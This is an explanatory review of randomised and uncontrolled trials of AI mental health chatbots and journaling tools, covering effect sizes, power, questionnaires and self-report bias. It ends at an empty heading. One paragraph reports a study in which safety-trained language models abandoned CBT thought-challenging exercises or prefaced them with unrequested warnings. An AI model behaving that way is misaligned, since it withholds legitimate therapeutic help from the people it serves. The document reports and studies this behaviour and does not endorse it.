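# Do AI mental health chatbots and journaling tools improve well-being? The trials and how they are designed

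## The tools and how a trial tests them

Mental health chatbots are programs that converse with a person, by text or voice, about depression, anxiety, stress or low mood. AI journaling tools use a language model to suggest topics for a person's private writing, ask about an entry or reply to it. Companies sell both to the public, mostly as phone apps, but many people instead discuss their problems with a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Estimates of how many people do so range from roughly a quarter to a half, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, but some of the surveys sampled the general population in Germany and the UK, while others sampled only Americans who already used chatbots.

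To test whether such a tool helps, researchers give it to some people, give others something else or nothing, and compare the results. Each result therefore depends on what the tool was compared with, which may be no treatment, another chatbot, an ordinary diary or a human therapist. A tool that looks impressive against one of these can look unremarkable against another.

### Four kinds of tool

The American Psychological Association's health advisory, APA (2025), covers generative chatbots, wellness apps that use generative AI and wellness apps with no AI. It includes products that people use for mental health even if their makers didn't intend that use. When reading a trial, it helps to ask where the on-screen text comes from.

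A rule-based chatbot picks its replies from lines that people wrote in advance. The approach goes back to ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. ELIZA searched for keywords and turned them into prompts, so a person who typed about issues with their mother was asked to say more about her. Woebot, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot, used a much larger version of this idea, a decision tree with suggested answers. A user who reported loneliness would read "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely", and other lonely users could expect much the same reply. Developers can check every line before users see it, but the conversation is stiff, and an answer the writers did not foresee can disrupt it.

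A generative chatbot writes a new reply each time using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. If a student types, "I failed my midterm. I'm obviously not cut out for this," a purpose-built chatbot, one designed for mental health support, might reply that a failed exam hurts, ask what the student wants from the conversation, and then offer to examine whether that conclusion is really obvious. Wayhaven, a purpose-built generative chatbot for American college students, works in roughly this way. In *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness*, Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues (2025) describe how the student picks a coach persona, such as a sports coach or a professor, names a concern and a goal, practises a technique and leaves with a plan.

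If the same student writes to a general assistant, it will probably reply with a few kind words and then a list of suggestions, such as seeing the professor, sleeping, making a study timetable and considering the counselling centre. Therapists who read chatbots' replies for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found this kind of advice generic and its tone directive, and thought the chatbots asked too few questions.

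With an AI journaling tool, the student does most of the writing. They might write half a page about the exam, and the app might then display below it, "You say everyone else passed. How do you know?" The student can answer, or close the app and keep the entry.

Real products do not fit neatly into these categories. Wysa began as a rule-based chatbot and now uses generative AI within a scripted framework, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. People also ask AI companions and role-play characters to act as therapists. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten popular "therapy" bots, only four of which were purpose-built.

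### What cognitive behavioural therapy asks a person to do

Most purpose-built tools borrow from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking therapy based on the idea that thoughts, actions and moods affect one another. Its best-known exercise is cognitive restructuring, or thought-challenging, which has three steps. A student who has failed an exam, for example, first notices the automatic thought ("I'm not cut out for this"). They then question it as a fair-minded outsider would, asking what the evidence is and what they would tell a friend in the same position. Last, they write a more balanced version, perhaps "I failed one exam that I started revising for too late."

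Behavioural activation starts with what a person does. Depressed people tend to drop activities they used to enjoy, which gives them fewer reasons to feel better, so the person schedules a walk or a phone call and does it whether or not they feel like it. The programme also includes mood records, relaxation exercises and short lessons about depression. In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Im and Woo (2025) found these components repeatedly across 14 studies.

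Developers like CBT because its exercises are short and come in a fixed order, and therapists already assign many of them as written homework. Other therapies also suit the format. The chatbot in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* delivers solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on goals and next steps.

### How developers make a generative chatbot

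The easiest way to turn a general language model into a support chatbot is to write a prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt can specify a therapeutic method, facts about the user and rules for dangerous topics, and *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* arranges these as layers. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers continue its training on example conversations, which therapists may have written for the purpose, until it tends to give similar replies. Preparing a good set of training conversations takes far more of clinicians' time than rewriting a prompt, which anyone can do in an afternoon.

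Neither method guarantees that the chatbot delivers the therapy, because a model can sound like a therapist while skipping the therapeutic exercise. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* raises this concern and calls for the same checks that supervisors apply to human trainees.

The tools usually also include crisis detection. The simplest versions scan messages for words such as "suicide" and respond with a helpline number. Keyword lists miss many crises because people in danger often do not use the listed words. Wayhaven combines automatic detection with an "SOS" button at the top of every screen that connects the user to a crisis line.

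Caution can also make chatbots worse at delivering therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 146 thought-challenging exercises and 29 harsher variants. One model's completion rate fell from 92% to 71% on the harsher material. Models abandoned the exercise or put safety warnings before it, whereas CBT calls for staying with the painful thought and questioning it. Other language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study measured how chatbots behave but not how that behaviour affects people.

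Companies often update the models behind their chatbots, but a trial tests only the version its participants used. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed commercial models without giving enough detail to identify the version.

### From Woebot to language models

Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, ran what was, to their knowledge, the first randomised trial of a text-only therapy chatbot. The researchers worked at Stanford and at Woebot Labs, which made the chatbot. They advertised on social media at an American university for students who felt depressed or anxious. Of the 115 respondents who confirmed their interest by email, the team judged 45 to be bots, which left 70 people aged 18 to 28.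 For two weeks, 34 of them had access to Woebot, and the other 36 got a link to a government e-book on depression in college students.

The Woebot group checked in about 12 times on average. At the end, its mean score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, was 11.1, compared with 13.7 in the e-book group. On the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety, the groups did not differ (17.4 and 16.8). Among the students who finished, anxiety fell in both groups.

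The result is modest, and the trial had clear weaknesses. The students knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. In the e-book group, 31% did not complete the final questionnaire, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The team did not follow the students beyond the two or three weeks. The e-book also contained no CBT and gave students no reason to return to it. As the authors pointed out, the trial therefore could not separate the benefit of a conversation from that of the exercises in it.

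For several years afterwards, most of the chatbots in trials were scripted too. Im and Woo's review covers 14 studies up to March 2025. Ten are randomised trials, and only one of those, of a chatbot called Therabot, tested a generative model. But most new products now run on language models, and Woebot's makers discontinued the app in 2025.

The best count of this shift comes from *Charting the evolution of artificial intelligence mental health chatbots* (Hua, Siddals and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 160 studies from 2020 to 2024. None of the 14 studies from 2020 used language models, compared with 45% of the 56 studies from 2024. The review also sorts studies by what they tested. Bench tests check a chatbot's output without treating anyone, feasibility studies measure whether people will use it and like it, and efficacy studies measure symptoms or similar outcomes over time. The last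 column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of study | Number of studies | Share that used language models | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench test | 13 | 77% | 10 |
| Feasibility | 72 | 24% | 17 |
| Efficacy | 75 | 16% | 12 |

The 16% is the share of efficacy studies that used a language model. The review's abstract wrongly states that only 16% of language-model studies tested efficacy. Later papers have repeated the mistake, including Suhas and colleagues and *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. By the review's own counts, about 12 of 39 language-model studies (31%) tested efficacy, nearly double the share stated in the abstract. These efficacy studies were not necessarily randomised trials.

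The label "AI" doesn't reliably show what kind of tool a study tested. About a quarter of the 21 studies with "AI" in the title tested a rule-based chatbot. More trials have appeared since the review's search ended, but in mid-2026 *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* still described most work in the area as small pilot or feasibility studies.

### Why trials assign people by chance

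People tend to download a mental health app when they feel worse than usual, and they tend to feel somewhat better a few weeks later whatever they do. In a study that follows only app users, all of that improvement looks like an effect of the app. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues' study of Wayhaven has this problem. The study admitted only students with raised depression or anxiety scores and gave all of them the chatbot. Their scores were lower a week later, but some fall was likely even without the chatbot.

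Comparing frequent users of an app with infrequent ones does not help much in judging whether it works. In an observational study of 129 Wysa users that Im and Woo describe, depression fell further among people who used the app more. The conversations may have helped, or people who were already recovering may have had more energy for them.

A randomised controlled trial gets round this by assigning people to groups at random. In the Woebot trial, a computer drew a number between 0 and 1 for each student. Those with a number below 0.5 got Woebot, and those above it got the e-book. Because the draw is unrelated to mood, motivation or anything else about the student, the two groups can differ at the start only by luck, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then calculate how large a difference luck alone would plausibly produce. Randomisation gives less protection if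 many people later drop out of one group, which is why the gap between 31% and 9% matters.

### Effect size, confidence interval and power

Suppose that depression scores fall by 6 points on average in a chatbot group and by 3 points in the comparison group. The chatbot's effect is the difference, 3 points, since the other 3 came without it. To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers divide the difference by the spread of people's scores (the standard deviation). If the spread is also 6 points, then

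d = (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5.

The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Some papers report g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.5 means the average person in the chatbot group does better than about 69% of the comparison group. Papers differ in which standard deviation they use, and the same difference in points gives a larger d when the people in the sample are very similar, so it helps to look at the points as well. In the Woebot trial, a difference of about 2.5 points on the PHQ-9 gave d = 0.44.

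The comparison group can change d a great deal. CBT for adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder is an example from outside software. *The efficacy of cognitive-behavioral therapy for adults with ADHD* (Solanto, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 17 trials in which broadly the same therapy had an effect of 1.03 against a waiting list, 0.66 against usual care and 0.32 against an active control such as relaxation or a support group.

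A single trial gives only an estimate, and the confidence interval shows how rough it is. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the trial. In the invented example, with 63 people in each group, the interval around the 3-point difference runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points. With 20 in each group, it runs from about −0.7 to 6.7, which includes zero, so luck alone could account for the result. For the Woebot trial, a rough calculation from the group sizes gives an interval for d of about −0.03 to 0.91, which just includes zero. But the published analysis, which gained some precision by adjusting for the students' starting scores, found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

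Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm. For two equal groups the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 15.7 / d².

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for the 5% risk and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For d = 0.5, the formula gives about 63 people per group. Because d is squared, halving it to 0.25 quadruples the required sample to about 251 per group.

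Fitzpatrick and colleagues wrote that 70 students would give them 80% power to detect d = 0.4. The formula gives about 98 students per group, or 196 in all. Adjusting for starting scores lowers the required number, but 35 per group would be enough only if starting and final scores correlated at about 0.8, and they don't state that assumption. Without the adjustment, the power to detect an effect of 0.4 was nearer 40%.

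A trial with low power is likely to miss a real benefit, and if it does find one, it is likely to overestimate it. With 35 people per group and no adjustment, a difference reaches statistical significance only if the observed d is about 0.47 or more. If the true effect is 0.3, such a trial will report a significant benefit only when chance raises its estimate by half or more. Many chatbot studies are even smaller. A pilot trial with 20 people per group has 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 or larger. Comparing two decent chatbots, whose true difference might be 0.2, would take nearly 400 people per group for the same power.

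## What counts as improvement

An effect size of 0.5 can describe a change in depression, happiness or hours of sleep, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured. The student who failed an exam could improve in several ways. They might have fewer symptoms, for example by sleeping through the night again. They might have greater well-being, which includes taking an interest in life and feeling close to other people. Their mood might improve for an hour, or they might function better day to day and go back to lectures. If a clinician had diagnosed depression, they might recover, meaning they no longer meet the criteria for it.

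These changes often go together, but one can happen without the others. Someone may feel happier after a pleasant conversation but still miss lectures all week, or go back to work while still feeling low. A happiness rating taken right after journaling measures mood at that moment and gives little evidence of how the person will be over the following month.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most trials in this field rely on a few short questionnaires that people fill in themselves. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams built the PHQ-9 from the nine diagnostic criteria for depression (*The PHQ-9*, 2001). People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety. *The Role of Physical Activity in the Reduction of Generalised Anxiety Disorder* lists its usual severity bands.

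The WHO-5 contains only positive statements. In the current edition (WHO, 2024), people rate how often each was true over the past two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100.

Affect scales list adjectives for feelings, and people rate how well each one describes them. Researchers score positive and negative affect separately because a person can feel a lot of both at once, like a bride who is happy and nervous. Someone may also become less tense without becoming more cheerful. The table includes one such scale, the Subcomponents of Affect Scale.

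| Scale | Sample item | Range | Bands or cut-off | Change usually considered noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe | About 2 to 4 points |
| GAD-7 | Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge | 0–21 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe | About 1.5 to 3 points |
| WHO-5 | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 0–100 | Below 50 suggests poor well-being | 10 points, by rule of thumb |
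| Affect scale | "Calm", "lively"; "tense", "angry" | 0–36 for each kind of affect | No standard bands | No agreed figure |

Scales for well-being and depression overlap. *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a review of 213 articles, found that the WHO-5 also works as a screening test for depression, although none of its items mentions sadness. A trial that reports better well-being and less depression may therefore have measured much the same change twice.

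A high PHQ-9 score is not enough to diagnose major depression. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 patients without knowing their scores. Of the 41 patients with major depression, 36 had scored 10 or more. Another 67 patients had also scored 10 or more, and about half of them had a milder depressive disorder. So only about a third of the patients who scored 10 or more had major depression. Before making a diagnosis, a clinician also has to rule out physical illness, ordinary grief and a history of mania.

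The PHQ-9 total also leaves out daily functioning. A final, unscored question covers how much the problems have interfered with work, home life and getting along with people. In the 2001 study, the correlation between scores and days lost to illness was only 0.39. A fall in the score is therefore weak evidence that someone has gone back to lectures.

### How much change a person notices

Researchers estimate how large a fall in score matters to patients by asking them whether they feel better and comparing the answers with their scores. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from 1,122 patients in two British depression trials to estimate the fall at which a patient was as likely as not to report feeling better. On average, it was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7.

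The threshold varied widely around the average. Patients with almost no symptoms had an even chance of saying they felt better without any fall in their score, whereas the most severely depressed needed a fall of as much as 14 points. Even when adjusted for starting severity, the threshold did not match what patients said about themselves in 28% of cases.

*How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) reports a lower figure, based on 400 British primary care patients interviewed four times at two-week intervals. Among patients with moderate symptoms, a fall of 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 or 1.5 on the GAD-7 best separated those who felt better from those who felt the same. The PHQ-9 scores of patients who reported improvement had fallen by about a fifth. The paper concludes that if a treatment has the same effect at every level of severity, people with mild symptoms are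 unlikely to notice it. This matters for chatbots because many of their trials recruit students or members of the general public.

A single person's score also moves around by chance. The smallest change that exceeds this noise with 95% confidence is

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM,

where SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the spread of scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability). Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and the √2 is there because both the first score and the second contain error. With a spread of 5.24 points and a reliability of 0.86, the SEM is about 1.96 and the detectable change about 5.4 points. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, pooled data from 42,548 people in 94 studies and got 5.7 points, which they suggest rounding up to six. They estimated reliability from how well the nine answers agreed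 with one another, because few studies had given people the questionnaire twice within a suitable interval.

A patient may well notice a fall of 4 points on the PHQ-9, but a clinician who sees only the two scores can't be confident that anything has changed. England's public talking-therapy services count a fall of at least 6 points as reliable improvement. They count recovery separately, and *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* explains that it requires a patient to start above the clinical cut-off and finish below it. American quality standards, which Wang and colleagues describe, define response as a fall of at least half and remission as a score below 5.

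These labels can conflict. A person whose score falls from 24 to 13 has improved reliably, but the 46% drop is too small to count as a response, and 13 is still above a cut-off of 10. Someone who goes from 10 to 9 has crossed the cut-off, but that change could easily be noise. If a trial reports only "recovery", much of its success may come from people who started at or just above the cut-off.

In a large trial, random errors mostly cancel out in the averages, so researchers can detect differences too small for patients to notice. Suppose 400 people get a chatbot and 400 wait. The chatbot group then averages 12 on the PHQ-9 and the waiting group 13, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, so the result is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.005). But scores of 12 and 13 are both in the moderate band, and a one-point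 difference could mean sleeping badly on several days a fortnight instead of on more than half of them.

An average difference of 1 point could still include a meaningful benefit for some people, even though it is below the patients' threshold of 3.7. That threshold applies to change within one person, and the average difference could be 1 point because one person in ten improved by 10 points and the rest did not benefit. Trials can show whether this happened by reporting how many people in each group improved by six points or more, alongside the averages.

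### The Flourish trial

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, an app that aims to build well-being in people who are not necessarily ill. Its main feature is a generative chatbot called Sunnie. The user logs an emotion, talks to Sunnie and gets a suggested activity, such as paying someone a compliment, writing down three good things or going for a walk. The app rewards activity with badges and sends a weekly summary. Its designers wanted it to encourage time with other people rather than long sessions with the chatbot.

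The trial took place in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at Chapman University, the University of Washington and Foothill College, a two-year college in California. Students were randomly assigned either to the app, which they were asked to use at least two days a week, or to a waiting list. Both groups filled in surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks, in exchange for course or research credit.

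At six weeks, positive affect was higher in the app group than in the waiting group (d = 0.33), while negative affect did not differ. The table gives the average scores at the start and at week six. Its last two columns show how much better the app group's change was than the waiting group's, in points and as a share of the spread in starting scores. Both columns are calculated here from the published averages, but the p-values come from the trial's own models.

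| Outcome (range) | App group | Waiting list | p | Gain in points | Gain as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect (0–36) | 18.9 → 19.4 | 18.5 → 17.2 | 0.020 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| Negative affect (0–36) | 12.8 → 12.3 | 13.4 → 12.9 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | 5.6 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 5.4 | 0.040 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Campus belonging (0–10) | 5.6 → 6.1 | 5.6 → 5.7 | 0.032 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Closeness to the university (1–7) | 3.3 → 3.5 | 3.2 → 3.3 | 0.072 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
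| Resilience (6–30) | 18.7 → 19.3 | 19.0 → 18.7 | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | 15.2 → 15.0 | 15.4 → 13.7 | 0.037 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | 44.6 → 44.9 | 45.0 → 44.3 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 0.15 |

For positive affect, the calculated gain of 0.26 is smaller than the published 0.33 because the app group started slightly ahead. About three-quarters of that gain came from a decline in the waiting group. The app group's own positive affect rose by less than half a point out of 36, and neither group's change was significant. Cachia and colleagues call this pattern buffering, meaning that the app protected students from a decline as the term went on. That is a legitimate benefit, since randomisation meant that both groups faced similar pressures, such as midterms.

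The trial also measured depression, anxiety, stress and confidence in academic work, and found no significant effect on any of them. The paper attributes this to a healthy sample, light use (5 to 20 minutes a week) and an app that does not target symptoms. This is plausible, but the trial does not test it against the simpler explanation that the app has no effect on distress.

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, the company that makes the app, and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three authors, who ran recruitment and data collection on the campuses, declare no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses and published its data and code, which made the calculations above possible. Outsiders can check the arithmetic, but that doesn't remove any influence the company had on the choice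 of measures or on what students heard about the app.

A more accurate summary than "improves well-being" would be that students with the app reported slightly more positive feelings and belonging than students who were waiting for it, and no less distress. The measures that changed do cover what psychologists usually mean by well-being, and most changed in the app's favour. The lack of an effect on depression doesn't contradict that. But "improves" suggests that students ended up feeling clearly better than when they started, and many readers will take "well-being" to include distress. The abstract also lists closeness to the community among its significant gains, although the p-value for closeness to the university was 0.07.

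### Advice that people follow without lasting benefit

People can also value a conversation and act on it without feeling better in the end. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of this by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, talked to GPT-4o, a general assistant, for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions for each of these groups. The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest.

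Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the hobby group tips on hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including short versions of the PHQ and GAD and the WHO-5, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group (a difference of 0.09). By the follow-up the gap had shrunk to 0.02, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. If the combined score has a standard deviation of about 1, as such scores usually do, this rules out a benefit of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over a chat about hobbies. People were slightly more likely to follow the model's advice when it had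 access to their personal details, and they ended up slightly better off than people who got impersonal advice, but no better off than the hobby group.

People who followed the advice about their problems improved more than those who ignored it, and rated it as more helpful by about one point on a five-point scale. People who followed hobby tips showed the same pattern, and their gain in well-being was if anything larger, so these differences are weak evidence that the advice about problems worked. Acting on any suggestion may lift people's spirits, or, as with Wysa's frequent users, those who did more may already have been readier to change.

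The trial tested one short conversation in the general population, with a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies, so it does not show what weeks of use would do for someone with depression. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also relied on participants' own reports of whether they followed the advice.

### When people know which group they are in

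People in a chatbot trial know whether they are using the chatbot, whereas depression drug trials give the comparison group a dummy pill so that patients don't know what they are taking. A student who has spent six weeks with an app may expect to feel better, want to please the researchers or want the effort to have been worthwhile. A student on a waiting list may be disappointed, or may see no reason to report progress. Each of these pushes self-ratings in the tool's favour, and a larger sample does not remove this bias because the errors all go in the same direction.

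In the Flourish trial, the app group read in the survey that they would be using a "free, science-based well-being app". The paper acknowledges that some of the effect could come from such expectations. As reassurance, it cites the students' written comments, in which 58% of those who answered described some improvement in their well-being. But the comments came from students with those same expectations, who were asked what using the app was like, and there was no comparison group for the comments.

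Self-report is still useful. No blood test can detect loneliness, and the person concerned usually knows more about it than anyone else. Researchers can reduce the bias by giving the comparison group something equally credible and by not telling participants which version the researchers hope will do better. Luettgau and colleagues partly did this by having the comparison group talk about hobbies with the same chatbot for the same length of time.

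### Many outcomes and few winners

A trial with many questionnaires has many chances to find something by luck. If a tool does nothing at all, each test still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

If the researchers then put the successful outcome in the abstract and the other 11 in a supplement, the tool will look effective to readers. Researchers can also report selectively when they measure the same problem with more than one questionnaire. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* measured depression in two ways. Compared with no intervention, its purpose-built chatbot significantly reduced PHQ-9 scores (d = 0.47), but the effect on a second depression scale was about half as large and not significant (d = 0.25), and the effect on the WHO-5 was smaller still (d = 0.12).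 Reporting only the PHQ-9 would have made the chatbot look much more effective.

Preregistration makes selective reporting of outcomes harder to hide. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan that names their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, and anyone can compare it with the published paper. Preregistration works best when the plan names one primary outcome, because a plan that lists 12 equal outcomes still gives the tool 12 chances to show a benefit.

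Researchers can correct for the remaining chances of a false alarm by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 12 outcomes a result needs p < 0.0042. The Holm version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

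The Flourish trial reported uncorrected p-values for 12 main outcomes, including four on distress and academic confidence. The smallest is 0.020, so none would survive any of these three corrections. The week-six difference in positive affect alone (p = 0.002) would, but that comparison ignores the fact that the app group started out higher. Still, six of the 12 results fell below 0.05, where chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, so something else probably shifted the students' answers. But because the measures overlap, a general tendency to answer cheerfully could have moved several of them at once, and the trial's results don't show which benefits are real.

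The trial of the solution-focused chatbot was stricter in preregistering eight comparisons and applying the Holm correction to them, but looser in using one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value for a result in that direction. One-tailed tests also cannot show that a harmful effect is statistically significant, which is a drawback when a tool might make some people worse.

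*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of relationship advice, is an example of fuller planning, although it did not test a treatment. It compared personalised and impersonal chatbots over five days. The researchers preregistered the study and set a smallest effect of interest, d = 0.30. In simulations that included the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 380 people per group gave at least 90% power. The final sample was 992 people instead of the planned 1,140. Stating a smallest effect makes a null result more informative, because readers can see what size of benefit the study was designed to detect.

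### Clinicians' ratings and later follow-up

An interviewer who doesn't know which group a person is in has no reason to favor either group. Clinicians can also ask what someone means by "tired", distinguish depression from grief and establish whether a disorder is still present, none of which can be done from a questionnaire total. They may also require a larger change than patients do before counting it as improvement. *The Effectiveness of Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation in Adolescents and Young Adults* uses a threshold of six PHQ-9 points, which other researchers had derived from clinicians' severity ratings. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues' patients felt better after an improvement of 3.7 points. The difference may be partly because the clinicians were rating sicker patients, whose depression had resisted treatment.

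Clinicians who interview participants still depend largely on what they are told, and a participant who mentions "my chatbot" reveals which group they are in. Interviews also cost far more than an online form, which helps explain why app trials often omit them. Cheaper checks on self-report include attendance records, sick days and whether someone starts another treatment.

When people complete a questionnaire matters as much as who does the rating. The PHQ-9, GAD-7 and WHO-5 all ask about the past two weeks. If people complete them just before and just after a 20-minute conversation, both sets of answers cover nearly the same two weeks, so any change mostly reflects the effect of current mood on memory. Even a two-week trial is barely long enough for the final questionnaire to cover only days when people had the tool.

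Depression often returns after it lifts, so a benefit at six weeks may be gone by six months. The Flourish trial stopped measuring at week six, while students still had the app, so it can't show whether the gains lasted or depended on continued use. A waiting list makes lasting effects hard to measure, because once the waiting students get the app, no untreated group is left for comparison.

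## Chatbots compared with no treatment

Some studies have no untreated group. Everyone gets the chatbot, and researchers compare participants' scores before and after. Developers often start with this design because it is quick and cheap. These studies can report large improvements, but they give little idea of how much the chatbot contributed.

### Two studies with no comparison group

Ash is a generative mental health chatbot from the American company Slingshot AI, which further trained a general language model on more than 900,000 hours of anonymised mental health transcripts. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 299 American adults who were recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms and scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. After 10 weeks, depression scores had fallen by d = 0.93 and anxiety scores by d =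 0.79. The falls were similar after 12 months (0.98 and 0.76), although only 35% of participants had used Ash in the second half of the year.

The researchers also grouped people by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity changed together. They classed 57.2% as "non-responding", 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly. The large non-responding group seems inconsistent with the average effect size of 0.93, which is a fall of about 4.6 PHQ-9 points if the researchers divided by the standard deviation of starting scores. If the non-responders hadn't changed at all, everyone else would have needed to improve by nearly 11 points on average. Many non-responders therefore probably improved a little, and the average doesn't describe either their change or that of the people who did well.

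The study also included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so poor outcomes among people who tried Ash once and dropped out could not lower the results. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, the fourth holds adviser shares in the company, and the fifth has received a research grant from it.

The Wayhaven study was smaller and much shorter. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues recruited 50 students at a public university in New Jersey, who used the chatbot for a week and averaged two sessions of about 15 minutes. Their mean score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, was 13.5 at the start. A week later it was 10.2 among the 41 who answered the last survey. The mean GAD-7 score went from 14.0 to 9.8.

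About two-thirds of that fall in anxiety appeared right after the first conversation, when the students had hardly any new days to report on. It seems more likely to reflect relief after a pleasant chat than recovery from an anxiety problem. Eighteen of the 50 students were also in treatment elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the improvement to Wayhaven.

### Why scores fall without treatment

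One reason is natural recovery. Many episodes of depression lift by themselves, exams end, people sleep better, and friends notice that something is wrong.

The other reason, regression to the mean, would operate even if nobody's underlying condition changed. Take someone whose PHQ-9 score is usually about 8 but drops to 6 in a good fortnight and rises to 11 in a bad one. A study that requires a score of 10 will admit this person only in a bad fortnight, and the next score will probably be closer to 8. The same thing happens on average in a whole sample. If m is the average score of everyone who applies, s is the average of those admitted and r is the correlation between scores at the two times, then with no treatment and no general recovery

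expected later score = m + r × (s − m).

Suppose applicants average 9, the trial admits those who score 10 or more, and this group averages 14. If scores taken 10 weeks apart correlate at 0.6, the group's expected later score is 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 12. That is an apparent improvement of 2 points, or d = 0.4 if the standard deviation is 5, even though nothing has happened to the participants. Stricter entry rules and noisier questionnaires make the fall larger.

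A before-and-after effect size includes all of this as well as the chatbot's effect, while a between-group effect size subtracts the change in similar people who didn't use the chatbot. In the invented trial used earlier to explain effect size, the between-group effect was d = 0.5, but a before-and-after comparison of the chatbot group alone would have given 1.0. Ash's before-and-after effect of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that Ash works better than a chatbot with a between-group effect of 0.5 in a randomised trial.

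Hull and colleagues accept that recovery or a placebo effect could explain their results, but argue that the improvement was too large for that. They cite a 16% improvement in the control groups of therapy trials, a placebo effect of g = 0.28 for digital tools and a 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission. These figures don't establish this. A remission rate counts people who became well, so it can't be subtracted from an average fall in points. The references also seem to be misplaced, since the paper cites a review of remission in untreated depression for the placebo figure. None of the three figures comes from people who answered Ash's advertisements and met its entry rules.

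### The Therabot trial

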